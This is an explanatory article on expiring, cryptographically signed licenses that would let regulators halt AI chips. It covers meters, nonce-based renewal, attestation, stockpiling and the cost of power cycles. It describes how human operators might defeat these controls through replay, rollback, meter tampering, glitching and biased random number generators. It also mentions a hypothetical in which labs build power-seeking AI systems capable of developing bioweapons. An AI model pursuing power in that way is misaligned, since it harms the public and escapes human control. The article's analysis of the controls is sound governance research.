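# Expiring licenses for AI chips: renewal periods, offline operation and trusted clocks

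## How an expiring AI chip license works

An expiring AI chip license is a digitally signed message that allows one particular chip to do a set amount of work or run for a set time. When that allowance runs out, the chip stops, slows down or rejects large jobs until a new license arrives. The issuer is the national regulator, treaty organisation or group of governments that signs the licenses. The operator is whoever holds and runs the chips, which are specialised processors used in data centers to train and run large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. An export license is a separate legal permit to ship goods abroad, though a government could make one license depend on the other.

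Nobody has reported an AI chip that runs under a government license of this kind. The idea came from a weakness in export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the restriction applies at the point of sale, and afterward the seller and the government mostly can't track the chips. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes one reported case. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. If those chips had needed licenses, they would have stopped working when their last license expired.

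Some proponents have a larger emergency in mind. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a leading laboratory discovers that a common way of building AI produces power-seeking systems able to develop bioweapons. Governments might then want to stop many chips, including those whose owners have broken no rules.

### Why permission lapses by default

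A remote "off" command can stop a chip only if it arrives, and an operator can block it by unplugging the network cable or putting the machines in a shielded room. Petrie points out that no signal reliably reaches a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. A deadman's switch, named after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go of it, avoids this problem because it doesn't need a signal to stop the chip. The chip runs only while it holds recent permission, and it shuts off if that permission isn't renewed.

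An expiring license requires the operator to request renewals, so the issuer can revoke permission by declining to renew, without having to find the chip. A license already on the chip stays valid until it expires, which limits the issuer's power. CNAS therefore presents the scheme as predictable for the user, and says that it neither implies nor recommends a shutdown button that an official could press at will.

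The drawback is that a law-abiding data center's chips also halt if its link to the issuer fails for long enough. If someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's signing key, the chips would halt for good. To reduce these risks, Petrie proposes keeping backup copies of the key in several places, issuing licenses that last for days rather than minutes, and delivering licenses in emergencies by satellite or on a physical storage device.

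A license can be delivered by hand because the chip checks it locally. The research organisation RAND called its version of the scheme "offline licensing" for this reason. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical model of how to govern AI agents, separates licensing into a slow loop and a fast loop. In the slow loop, people decide whether to sign another license. The fast loop runs on the device, where it measures use against the license and needs no network.

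### One license, from request to expiry

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, follows a single license through in enough detail to serve as the example. (That design counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work; other designs measure other things.)

The operator first collects each chip's device ID, a unique number that the operator can read but should not be able to change. The operator sends these IDs to the issuer by email or through a web portal, perhaps with a statement of who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If the issuer approves, it writes a small file for each chip containing the device ID, a serial number for the license, and a usage allowance, which is the amount of work the chip may still do. Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles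 a second would use that up in just under six days.

The issuer then digitally signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret. Every chip carries the matching public key and uses it to check the signature. Changing even one digit of the file makes the signature invalid. Because the chip holds only the public key, an operator who takes one apart finds nothing that can be used to forge licenses. The operator could still try to replace the issuer's public key with another, so Petrie's 2024 design keeps the key inside protected firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device), and the 2025 design hardwires it into the circuit.

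Whoever holds the private key can license any chip in the scheme, so *Resourced Authority* treats holding the key as holding the governing power. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group, so that one theft or one corrupt official is not enough to license chips. Chip makers could distribute the licenses from their existing servers, but Petrie thinks they should probably not decide who gets them, because refusing a customer would be bad publicity.

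When the chip starts up, or when it has used up its previous allowance, it looks in its memory for a license and runs four checks:

1. The device ID in the license matches the chip's own. Without this, one license could run thousands of chips.
2. The license's serial number is higher than that of any license the chip has used before.
3. The allowance is a sensible number, and not, for example, negative.
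4. The signature matches the file and the issuer's public key.

If the license passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally. The meter falls with every cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and computes nothing until one arrives.

The serial number is meant to prevent replay, which means presenting an old, genuine message as if it were new. A signature does not prevent replay, because the old license carries the issuer's genuine signature. In a related attack called rollback, the operator restores the chip's memory or firmware to an earlier genuine state, such as one from before the chip used up its license or before the licensing rule existed.

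Much of the protection against altered or outdated firmware comes from two existing security features, secure boot and attestation. Secure boot makes a chip check the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before running it, which blocks altered versions. Manufacturers add a stored minimum version number that can only increase, to block genuine but outdated versions. In attestation, a device signs a report on its identity, firmware or state. An issuer could require such a report before each renewal to confirm that the chip runs the right firmware and that the operator has used earlier licenses instead of saving them.

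### What the meter counts, and what happens at zero

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) uses RAND's division of any such scheme into licenses, meters and throttling actions. A throttling action is whatever the chip does to itself when it has no valid license.

A meter can count almost anything that rises with use, such as elapsed time, hours switched on, energy, arithmetic operations, or data moved in and out of memory. Energy and clock cycles show roughly how busy a chip has been, while traffic between chips is a better sign that many of them are working on one model. Counting several quantities at once makes cheating harder, because a chip that draws full power while its cycle count barely rises has probably been tampered with.

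Much of the counting hardware already exists. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the H100 has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. But engineers built them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers repurposing these counters the cheapest way to build a meter, but also the least secure against an operator who wants to cheat.

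Designs differ in what a chip does when its allowance reaches zero. Petrie's chips stop altogether. In the 2025 version, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each control a piece of essential logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data, and each blocks its piece when its own allowance runs out. Under RAND's January 2024 proposal, as Ansari reports it, an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its performance. Ten thousand expired chips would then do the work of about a hundred, too little to train a leading model, but each machine would still respond. O'Gara and colleagues add that a chip could throttle only one capability, such as memory transfers.

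A milder rule might require a current license only for jobs above some size and let the chip run smaller ones freely. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, proposes a tamper-proof processor on each device that checks every computation against a set of rules. These rules could limit a computation's type and size or require compliance with a licensing scheme.

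That is the least burdensome outcome for ordinary users but probably the hardest to enforce, because the chip has to recognise a large job and an operator can split a large job into small ones. Ansari describes the same tactic for avoiding reporting thresholds for cloud computing. The training run of BLOOM, an open language model, could pass on paper as 58 separate runs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations each. Stopping the chip completely avoids the problem because the chip doesn't have to identify what it is computing. Petrie gives this as one reason to expect the licensing firmware to be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits that Nvidia put into some of its chips in 2021.

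### The attacker owns the chip

Most computer security protects a device's owner from other people, but an expiring license has to withstand the chip's own operator, who has a motive to break it. The operator has physical access to the chip, can buy spares to practise on, and may have years to work on an attack. Security features that work well in a cloud data center can fail under those conditions. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, warns that makers of commercial security hardware do not usually design it to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access.

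How much resistance a license needs depends on who that attacker is, and the January 2024 report distinguishes three settings:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. A large cloud company under domestic law would be a plausible case.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden, as a smuggling network would, or a government quietly breaking an agreement.
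- In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not mind who finds out. A state that has seized a foreign company's data center fits the description.

The difference between covert and open attackers matters most for policy. If attackers fear discovery, it can be enough that tampering leaves marks an inspector will find, and CNAS regards tamper-evident chips as a feasible next step where occasional inspections are possible. Inspections don't deter attackers who have stopped caring about discovery, so the lock itself has to withstand their tampering.

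The licensing mechanism has to hold across many chips, but not necessarily on every one. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and Petrie sets the goal of preventing unauthorized use of 10,000 or more. Its main opponent is a secret billion-dollar private project, and its ambitious case is a state openly attacking its own chips. Ansari judges that state laboratories can rewire a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam, but that doing so to thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible. A firmware flaw, once found, may unlock every chip of the same model at little extra cost. A back door added during design or manufacturing would have the same effect.

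### Where the idea came from and how ready it is

The idea of using technology to confine exported goods to authorized users predates the current concern with AI chips. *Digitizing Export Controls*, published in December 2021 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, explored this idea. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department asked for hardware features that might justify exempting a chip from its controls. Two proposals for licenses on AI chips, the CNAS report and the RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, appeared within ten days of each other in January 2024. The CNAS report called them "operating licenses" and proposed that a dedicated security module on the chip enforce them. Petrie's firmware design followed in April.

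Early estimates of how long this would take were hopeful. CNAS thought leading chip firms could develop adequately secured hardware in 18 months to four years. Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and deployment about a year. That approach would be faster but would protect less well against physical attack.

By April 2026, the literature still described no working prototype of the central parts of an expiring license. That month, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that production systems or functional prototypes exist, "near-term" means that only engineering remains, "requires R&D" means that the mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that there is no clear path to building it.

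| Mechanism | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|
| Metering of operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Signed authorization that needs periodic renewal | Near-term on existing commercial security hardware; requires R&D to resist determined attackers |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Slowdown or shutdown when a license lapses | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Licensing of large computations | Currently deployable as a reporting duty; requires R&D if the hardware enforces it |

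The political rating reflects an objection that engineering cannot remove. A few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would be able to switch off other countries' computers, so the importing countries have strong reason to resist. The mechanism would also take time to spread. Ansari allows four years after development for enough of the chips in use to carry it.

Existing projects resemble an expiring chip license or implement only part of one. The closest commercial example was Intel On Demand, which sold licenses to unlock features of server processors and which RAND cited as a precedent. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* reports that Intel has since wound down the program, archiving its code in November 2025. Fist (2024) describes a November 2023 demonstration in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the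 security startup Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to block unauthorized use of an AI model. The license covered the model rather than the chip. *FAARM* (2025) tested a firmware check for Mali graphics processors that rejected unsigned and outdated versions. The test ran entirely in software emulation, and the paper addresses secure boot and rollback protection but does not cover licensing.

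*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) states that chips can verify operating licenses offline and renew them whenever a connection or a courier is available. This fairly describes the designs, but current hardware falls well short of them.

Proposals differ most on how a chip should determine that its permission has run out, and there are four main views:

- The chip should count its own use and stop when it has spent the allowance.
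- The chip should issue a fresh request each time and accept only a license made for that request.
- The license should carry an expiry date, which the chip compares with a clock.
- Chips should not expire at all, and governments should track where they are and enforce the law against their owners, an approach closer to the draft US Chip Security Act, which, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, avoids mandating kill switches and leaves throttling for later study.

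## Licenses that count use instead of time

To enforce a license that limits use, a chip has to count its use, check the license's signature and record which licenses it has already used up. It doesn't need to track the date, whereas a license with an expiry date requires a clock that keeps running while the machine is off and that the operator cannot set back.

An operator could easily stretch a time-based license by slowing the calendar clock while the chip kept working at full speed. Counting cycles also prevents this kind of cheating. A processor works in step with a clock signal, a regular electrical pulse, and a cycle meter counts the pulses. As long as the meter counts the same pulses that drive the arithmetic, slowing them slows the chip by the same factor, and the operator gets no extra computation.

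A limit on operations is also closer to what governments have tried to regulate. As Ansari recounts, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a way to pause AI development worldwide, using licenses that also count operations. A national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a budget of operations, and training runs above a certain size would need a renewal.

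Licenses that count use also help sites without a network. In the basic version of Petrie's 2024 firmware design, only the chips' device IDs have to leave an air-gapped data center (one with no outside connection). The operator can load a license in June that the issuer signed in March, so a late delivery does no harm as long as the site still has licenses in hand. But because these licenses don't expire on a set date, operators can also stockpile them, which causes most of the problems with this approach.

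### Three licenses on one chip

Petrie set out to write the simplest version that would work. It had to be unobtrusive for approved owners, difficult for everyone else, deployable within a year and easy to replace with something stronger. He took Nvidia's H100 product brief to imply that the chip already had the most important security features, though he could not tell how much protected memory was free.

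Suppose the issuer sends one chip three licenses, numbered 41, 42 and 43, each for the 10<sup>15</sup> cycles in Petrie's sample. The operator copies all three into the chip's memory. Petrie recommends storing several at once so that the chip doesn't stop if the next license is late. In a large training job, thousands of chips usually work in step, so one halted chip can delay the rest.

The chip starts, verifies its firmware and finds license 41, which passes all four checks. The chip records the license as spent before adding 10<sup>15</sup> cycles to its meter. If it added the cycles first, it could start work while the operator stopped the memory from recording the license.

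At two billion cycles a second, the meter reaches zero after 5.8 days. The chip halts, searches its memory again, accepts license 42 and resumes. At the end of day nine the power fails, with about 45% of license 42 unused. That remainder is lost, because the chip accepts only a license numbered higher than any it has already used, so the operator can't load 42 again when the power returns. The chip accepts license 43, runs until late on day fifteen, then halts and stays halted because it finds no usable license in memory. Without the power cut, the three licenses would have lasted more than 17 days.

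Nobody can tell exactly when such a license will expire, because graphics chips change speed as they work. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, show how to lock an Nvidia chip at 1.98 billion cycles a second, but warn that doing so wastes energy or reduces performance. On a busy chip, the sample license lasts 5.8 days at that speed and 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

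### Why a power cut wipes the allowance

Petrie's chip loses its remaining allowance at power-off because storing it would require memory that the chip can rewrite but nobody can write to from outside, which is hard to secure. With ordinary flash memory, an operator could copy the contents while the allowance was full, run the chip for five days, switch it off and put the copy back. Because the chip wipes the allowance at power-off, a restart can never restore what has been used. In Petrie's 2025 design, which has thousands of separate blocking circuits, every circuit also starts at zero when the power comes on.

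Approved owners lose running time this way when they restart machines for repairs, updates and faults. A restart at a random moment wastes half a license on average, or nearly three days of running. Smaller licenses would waste less, but the operator would have to load them more often.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a way to lose less of the allowance at a restart. The chip keeps a running total of its use in fast memory and copies it to flash at intervals, perhaps once an hour, because constant writing is slow and wears flash out. A capacitor, which stores a small electric charge, powers one last copy if the supply fails. An operator might try to cut the power at a moment that spoils this copy, so the chip could instead add a set amount to its recorded use at each start. The owner would then lose a little allowance at each restart rather than several days' worth. Both methods need flash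 memory that the operator can't rewrite, a requirement that Petrie's rule avoids.

Until someone solves this problem, an issuer that wants to be fair has to send spare licenses to cover restarts, and a site that restarts less often than expected keeps the spares.

### Which quantity to count

Petrie gives four reasons for counting clock cycles:

- Cycles are the closest measure of how long a chip has been in use, and time in use is a simple thing to write a rule about.
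- His design only has to enable or disable chips, so it doesn't need a detailed account of what they do.
- Every AI chip can count cycles.
- A chip probably has several hardware clocks, whose counts it could compare to detect tampering.

RAND's list of possible meters, which O'Gara and colleagues reproduce, is much longer. Each quantity has some drawback as the basis for a license.

| Meter | What a high reading suggests | Drawback |
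|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | The chip has run for a long time | Shows little about how much the chip computed |
| Hours switched on | The chip has had power for a long time | Charges an idle chip as much as a busy one |
| Arithmetic operations | Matrix multiplication, the bulk of AI work | Operations vary greatly in size and speed |
| Memory traffic | Movement of model weights, intermediate results and training data | Depends on how efficiently the program uses memory |
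| Traffic between chips | Many chips training or running one model | Misses work that fits on a single chip |
| Energy | The chip has been busy | The energy cost of an operation varies |

Operations seem the natural unit to count, since the legal thresholds use them, but how long a budget of operations lasts depends heavily on the kind of arithmetic. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak speeds of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, as 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers in its general-purpose cores and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers in its specialised matrix circuits. A license for 10<sup>20</sup> operations would last 59 days at the first speed and less than two at the second. A meter that counted only floating-point operations, the kind named in most proposals, would miss the integer operations. The issuer would have to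 decide how much of the budget each kind of operation should use.

An inspector can measure energy from outside the chip, with a meter on the power cable, but converting the reading into an amount of computation is difficult. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values involved, where the data sits and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power readings alone limit computation only weakly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that when one meter covers a whole server or building, the inspector must also estimate and subtract the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors, which adds error.

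Cycles are no better as a measure of computation. The A100 can do 32 times as many operations per cycle in one number format as in another. Newer chips also tend to do more in each cycle, so the same license would allow more computation on a newer model unless the issuer adjusted the allowance. O'Gara and colleagues credit Petrie with the view that cycles are an effective proxy for the operations used in training, but Petrie makes the narrower claim that cycles track time in use. This is probably enough for a scheme that only turns chips on and off. A regulator that wanted to cap the size of training runs would need to count operations and accept the extra complexity.

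### Keeping the meter honest

Operators will want a usage meter to undercount, whatever it measures. The debugging counters now on AI chips do little to prevent this, because users can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues want secure meters that can be reset only at approved times, such as when a license is renewed. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that tamper-resistant ways of reading such counters do not yet exist.

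Petrie considers three attacks. First, an operator could interfere with the wires that carry the signal to the meter, so that the count falls too slowly. Second, the operator could find a way to use the chip that avoids the firmware's check of the meter against the allowance. Petrie proposes tying that check to something that the chip must do often and that is hard to disable. Third, the operator could disable the mechanism that stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Petrie offers no general defence against this attack, because it depends on how the manufacturer builds that mechanism.

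He adopts RAND's suggestion for countering the first attack, which is to take several readings and check that they agree. How much this helps depends on which readings the chip compares. The firmware normally sets the speeds of the chip's clocks, so it can predict closely how their counts should relate. Energy and operations are much more loosely related, since a legitimate program can use a lot of energy for few operations, or little energy for many. The chip would have to accept a wide range of ratios between the two, and an operator could cheat within that range. Comparing them might catch a meter that has almost stopped, but it would probably miss one that runs 10% slow.

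A failed check must also carry a penalty, or the operator could adjust the attack until the readings matched. Petrie suggests that the chip discard the rest of its current license. However, an honest owner with a faulty sensor would then lose several days' allowance, and a determined attacker could still practise on a few chips, accept the loss of their licenses and then use the working method on thousands.

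The 2025 design makes that last step harder. The allowance in each security circuit falls by one with every operation the circuit permits, and Petrie suggests giving each circuit several redundant counters. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits on every chip without damaging the logic beside them. Ansari favours reusing existing counters for domestic rules in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and using a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure for international verification.

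### Saved licenses

Stockpiling requires no tampering. The operator leaves some licenses unused, and they remain valid after the issuer stops signing new ones.

An operator could save up a large number of licenses by leaving chips idle. Suppose the issuer sends every chip a license every six days, and an operator with 20,000 chips runs half of them and leaves the other half idle. After a year, each idle chip has about 60 saved licenses, enough for 11 months at full speed. If the issuer then declares an emergency and stops renewing, those 10,000 chips can keep working for that long. Device IDs prevent the operator from moving licenses between chips, but they don't prevent this, because each chip uses the licenses it saved itself.

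The issuer has no good way to cancel licenses it has already sent. It could send a license with a much higher serial number, which would make the chip reject all the lower ones, or new firmware with a different public key, which would invalidate every old license. Both methods work only if the operator loads the new license or installs the firmware.

Petrie replies that issuers could demand an attestation report, signed with a private key held inside the chip, before sending more licenses. If the report included the number of the last license used, the issuer could see that a chip had not used licenses 44 to 50 and refuse to send 51. An issuer could allow each chip one license in use and one spare, and send another only when the chip reports that it has started the spare. No chip could then have more than two full licenses left when renewals stop, enough for just under 12 days of running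 at two billion cycles a second.

This works partly because restarting the chip, as after a power cut, wipes its meter. The report proves that the chip has loaded a license, not that it has used it up. But an operator can't build up a balance by loading one license after another, because the chip looks for a new license only when its meter is empty or when it restarts. A chip that kept its allowance through a restart would also have to report how much remained.

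An operator who extracted a chip's private key could forge its reports and resume building a reserve, but each chip has its own key, so the operator would have to repeat the work on every chip. Petrie rates attestation as medium in importance, below firmware protection and secure memory. That seems too low for an issuer that mainly wants to be able to stop chips in an emergency, because without attestation the operator's reserve has no fixed limit.

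Even with perfect reports, the 12 days are days of running, and the operator can use them at any time. At half speed, they last 24 days. A chip that is switched on but has no work may use its allowance slowly or not at all, since processors often slow or stop their clocks to save power. A spare license on a chip in a warehouse lasts indefinitely. An operator with 100,000 chips could also run a job on 10,000 of them until their licenses ran out, save the partly trained model and continue on the next 10,000. Repeating this would keep 10,000 chips running for almost four months.

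The issuer can therefore cap how much more work the chips will do, but it can't name a day by which they will all have stopped. The cap may be enough for an agreement that limits total training. A cap is poorly suited to an emergency in which governments want every chip off by a certain date, or to a treaty whose members fear that one of them is holding chips in reserve. O'Gara and colleagues suggest real-time clocks, so that a license could carry a date after which the chip would reject it.

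Attestation also makes counting less attractive for disconnected sites. The issuer can no longer send licenses one way from a list of device IDs, because each renewal has to wait for a signed report from the chip. If the chip must send a message before every renewal, that message could itself be the license request. Petrie offers such requests as the fallback for chips that have no secure memory to record which licenses they have used.

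## Licenses granted only against a fresh request from the chip

In Petrie's 2025 design for embedded off-switches, requests from the chip, previously a fallback, became the normal way to renew a license. The chip generates a single-use random number, called a nonce, and the issuer signs it. The resulting license works only for that nonce.

The best argument for this arrangement is that it makes licenses very hard to stockpile. A license made for a nonce works for only one circuit on one chip, and only until that chip loses power, which erases the nonce and makes the chip generate another. Chips in a warehouse therefore can't hold spare licenses. If the issuer stops signing, every chip switched off then stays unusable, and every running chip stops at its next power cut, if not before.

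### What one security block does

Petrie calls the thousands of small circuits on each chip security blocks. Each one makes its own requests and keeps its own allowance:

1. When the power comes on, the block sets its allowance to zero and blocks the piece of logic it controls.
2. It generates a random nonce and makes it available for the operator to send to the issuer.
3. The issuer, if it approves, signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature as a license.
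4. The block checks the license against its current nonce and the issuer's public key. If both match, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. It generates a new nonce straight away, so the operator can request the next license while the chip is still working.

The logic that a block controls can be very simple, such as a switch that sends data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Each block's allowance counts operations, so the busiest blocks run out first, and the chip then begins to fail. How long a license lasts therefore depends partly on the program the chip is running.

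The signature checker takes up nearly all of the block. Petrie cites a compact circuit of about 9,000 logic gates, or under 40,000 transistors, while the random number generator needs about 70. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The circuits that send nonces out of the chip and bring licenses into it need no special protection. An operator who tampers with them can lose or delay licenses but can't make the chip accept a false one, so a small processor already on the chip could relay both nonces and licenses.

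### Why an old license doesn't work twice

A replayed license works only if a block generates the same nonce again. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, so there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. He supposes that the issuer has already signed 36 trillion licenses, roughly what a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use in five years at two licenses per block per day. (His footnote says 1,000 blocks, which would give a tenth as many licenses.) The chance that a new nonce matches one in an earlier license is about 10<sup>-25</sup>.

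An operator can try repeatedly, since every power cycle produces new nonces. If all ten billion blocks on those million chips generated a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of even one match would be about one in six million. A match would unlock only one block, for the length of one license.

These odds depend on the nonces being random. If an attacker could bias the generators so that they produced only about a million different values, one chip with 10,000 blocks and daily licenses would receive more than a million licenses within four months. The operator could save these and replay them when nonces repeat. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness in each block, but admits that the integrity of random number generators is hard to verify. He also sketches a variant that replaces the random number with a block ID and a stored license counter. The most worrying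 case seems to be a bias caused by something all the blocks share, such as the supply voltage, because having thousands of blocks would not protect against it.

The chip relies on its random number generators but, like other chips that count use, needs no calendar clock. The main design also needs no permanent memory that the chip can write to, because losing power wipes both the allowance and the nonce. The chip stores no secrets.

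### What the redundancy protects against

Having thousands of blocks helps most against attacks that require separate effort for each block. In a glitching attack, for instance, the attacker disturbs a circuit with a laser or a voltage pulse so that it skips a check. Such attacks are unreliable even on one circuit, and Petrie suggests varying the timing of the checks so that a single pulse can't catch every block at the same stage. He also suggests detectors that reset the allowance when they sense a glitch, though a false alarm would then make an honest owner lose the rest of the license.

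Identical blocks would all share any flaw in their design, however, so Petrie proposes putting several independently designed kinds of block on each chip and using mathematical methods to check each design for logical errors. An attacker might also write a program that uses only parts of the chip that no block controls. To prevent this, Petrie wants auditors to examine the chip's layout and confirm that several blocks control every path for computation or data.

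The redundancy also raises the risk that a chip will fail for an honest owner. An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks, but one broken part can spoil a computation, so the owner needs nearly all of them to work. If one block in a million failed to accept valid licenses, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a faulty one. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, and expects chip makers to manage the risk as they do for other ready-made circuits.

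### The cost of a power cycle

A training job that restarts after a crash doesn't change the allowance, so it needs no new license, but a chip that loses power needs a new license for every block. Published failure rates count both kinds of event together.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, list the causes of 678 unexpected interruptions to a recurring training job at Meta. The job ran on about 32,000 GPUs, or graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip. The causes can be sorted roughly by whether the chip would have lost power:

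| Cause of the interruption | Number | Would the chip lose power? |
|---|---|---|
| Software bugs, network faults, communication timeouts, numerical errors, unknown | 189 | Usually not |
| Server reboots, operating-system faults, maintenance | 119 | Probably |
| Faults in chips, memory, drives, connections or cooling | 370 | Often, during a reset or repair |

Interruptions involved a power cycle 18% of the time if we count only the middle row, and 72% if we also count the last row. Even the lower figure holds only if a reboot clears the allowance, which would depend on how the chip maker wired the blocks.

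The range is similar on other clusters. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a report on 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. It also cites a study of 256 GPUs, where restarting the software could resolve 73%. The remaining 27% to 77% of failures may have needed a reset, a repair or a replacement.

Meta's job suffered 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight in each server, would have 29 interruptions a day. Salpekar and colleagues give a higher rate for a cluster of this size, one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of failures on 504 GPUs, cites an estimate of roughly one every 30 minutes, or 48 a day.

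Combining the low figures gives about 5 server restarts a day (40 chips), and combining the high ones gives about 58 (460 chips). *ReviveMoE* (2026) provides a rough check, citing hardware failure rates at IBM of 2% to 5% a month. If those are rates per server, this cluster would have 8 to 21 failures a day.

Under daily licenses, all 100,000 chips already send requests every day, so the restarts would add less than half a percent to the number of requests. The time spent waiting for licenses matters more. If the cluster had no spares and each restarted server held up the job for an hour while waiting for its licenses, the waits at the high estimate would total more than 24 hours a day.

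Spare servers solve most of this problem. Meta's engineers already reserve some GPUs as standbys. A standby could hold valid licenses and would use very little of its allowance while idle, because the meter counts operations. If the issuer took a full day to answer each request, about 58 servers, under 0.5% of the total, would be waiting at any time. The cluster would need that many spares, plus a few for days when more servers are waiting. Some repairs take so long that a short wait for a license would matter little. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of 1,168 Nvidia GPUs, describes an incident that took 23 node hours from clearing a server of jobs to finishing the reboot.

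These figures leave out planned restarts, such as those for updates. *From Detection to Recovery* also notes that operators remove servers for poor performance or as a precaution, not just for confirmed hardware faults. The real number of power cycles could therefore be well above the estimate.

The hardest case is a power cut to a whole site. With 10,000 blocks on each of 100,000 chips, the site would produce a billion nonces, about 16 gigabytes of data, and could not resume full work until the issuer had signed them. An issuer supplying a million such chips with two licenses per block per day would need to make about 231,000 signatures a second. If it used all of that capacity for the one site, signing the licenses would take 72 minutes. Using 1,000 blocks per chip would reduce both the data and the time by a factor of ten. Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip fits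 1,000 blocks better than 10,000, which would need 160 kilobytes.

### Building up a reserve by asking often

Requiring a fresh request for each license prevents an operator from saving licenses for later, but the operator can still build up allowance. In Petrie's design, every valid license adds to the allowance the block already has, with no upper limit. If each license is worth one day of work and the operator requests one every hour, the chip gains 24 days of allowance each day and uses one. After ten days it has 230 days in reserve.

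A power cut would erase this reserve, but the failure estimates above are only 0.15 to 1.7 power cycles per server per year. If these cycles occur at random, between 43% and 93% of servers would keep their reserves for six months. An operator planning to defy the issuer could raise that share by postponing maintenance and installing backup power.

The issuer could refuse requests that come too often, but it would first have to know which chip each request came from. The main design includes no way to identify the chip, since a nonce is only a random number. An approved operator could therefore collect licenses for smuggled chips, or use the quota for 20,000 chips to build up allowance on 10,000. Giving each block a permanent ID at the factory, and having the block accept only licenses that contain its ID, would solve this without rewritable memory.

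Even then, the issuer couldn't tell whether an operator was hoarding licenses or had restarted a chip after a power failure. In both cases, a chip that received a one-day license in the morning requests another that afternoon. If the issuer refuses, a law-abiding site loses a server for the rest of the day whenever the power fails. If it agrees, an operator can build up a reserve by claiming frequent power failures. The issuer could require a signed report of the remaining allowance, but the chip would need a secret key to sign it, and the main design is attractive partly because it doesn't need one.

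The block is the better place for the limit because it tracks how much allowance it has left. Instead of adding a day to the allowance, a valid license could top it up to a fixed maximum of one day. A chip that had just restarted would receive a full day, while one that already had 23 hours would receive one more hour. The issuer could then approve every request from an approved chip without judging why it came early.

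*Resourced Authority* proposes a hardware maximum that, as described, limits the budget in each license. An operator could get around this limit with many small licenses, so the maximum has to cover the total allowance in the block.

With a one-day maximum, the operator could still have a full allowance on the chip and an unused license signed for the block's current nonce. The chip could then do up to two days of full-speed work after the issuer refused further licenses. As with any usage meter, the allowance would last longer if the chip were idle or slowed. A maximum built into the circuit is also permanent, so the issuer could later choose shorter licenses but couldn't exceed the maximum for a site that had good reason to need more time.

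### A block that uses no cryptography

In case someone eventually breaks the signature method, perhaps with a quantum computer, Petrie suggests adding some blocks that check a shared secret instead. The manufacturer writes 10,000 random bits into each of these blocks, using antifuses (tiny links that change permanently when programmed), and gives the issuer a copy. The block's nonce selects 50 positions, and a valid license must contain the bits at those positions.

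Each license reveals up to 50 bits to the operator who carries it, so Petrie makes these licenses monthly and allows about 100 over five years. Monthly renewals would use 60, leaving 40 for restarts, or eight a year. That is more than enough for the failure rates estimated above, but frequent planned restarts could use up the allowance.

At worst, 100 licenses reveal 5,000 bits, half of the secret. The operator would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request and need up to 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, attempts to guess the rest. Petrie adds a one-second delay to each attempt, so trying them all would take about a year.

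An attacker could do better against a single block by restarting it until the nonce required mostly known bits. About one nonce in 2,100 would require at least 37 of them, leaving at most 13 to guess, which takes just over two hours. This works poorly against a chip with thousands of these blocks, because each restart gives every block a new nonce and resets its allowance to zero. The attacker would need most of the blocks to get easy nonces at the same time.

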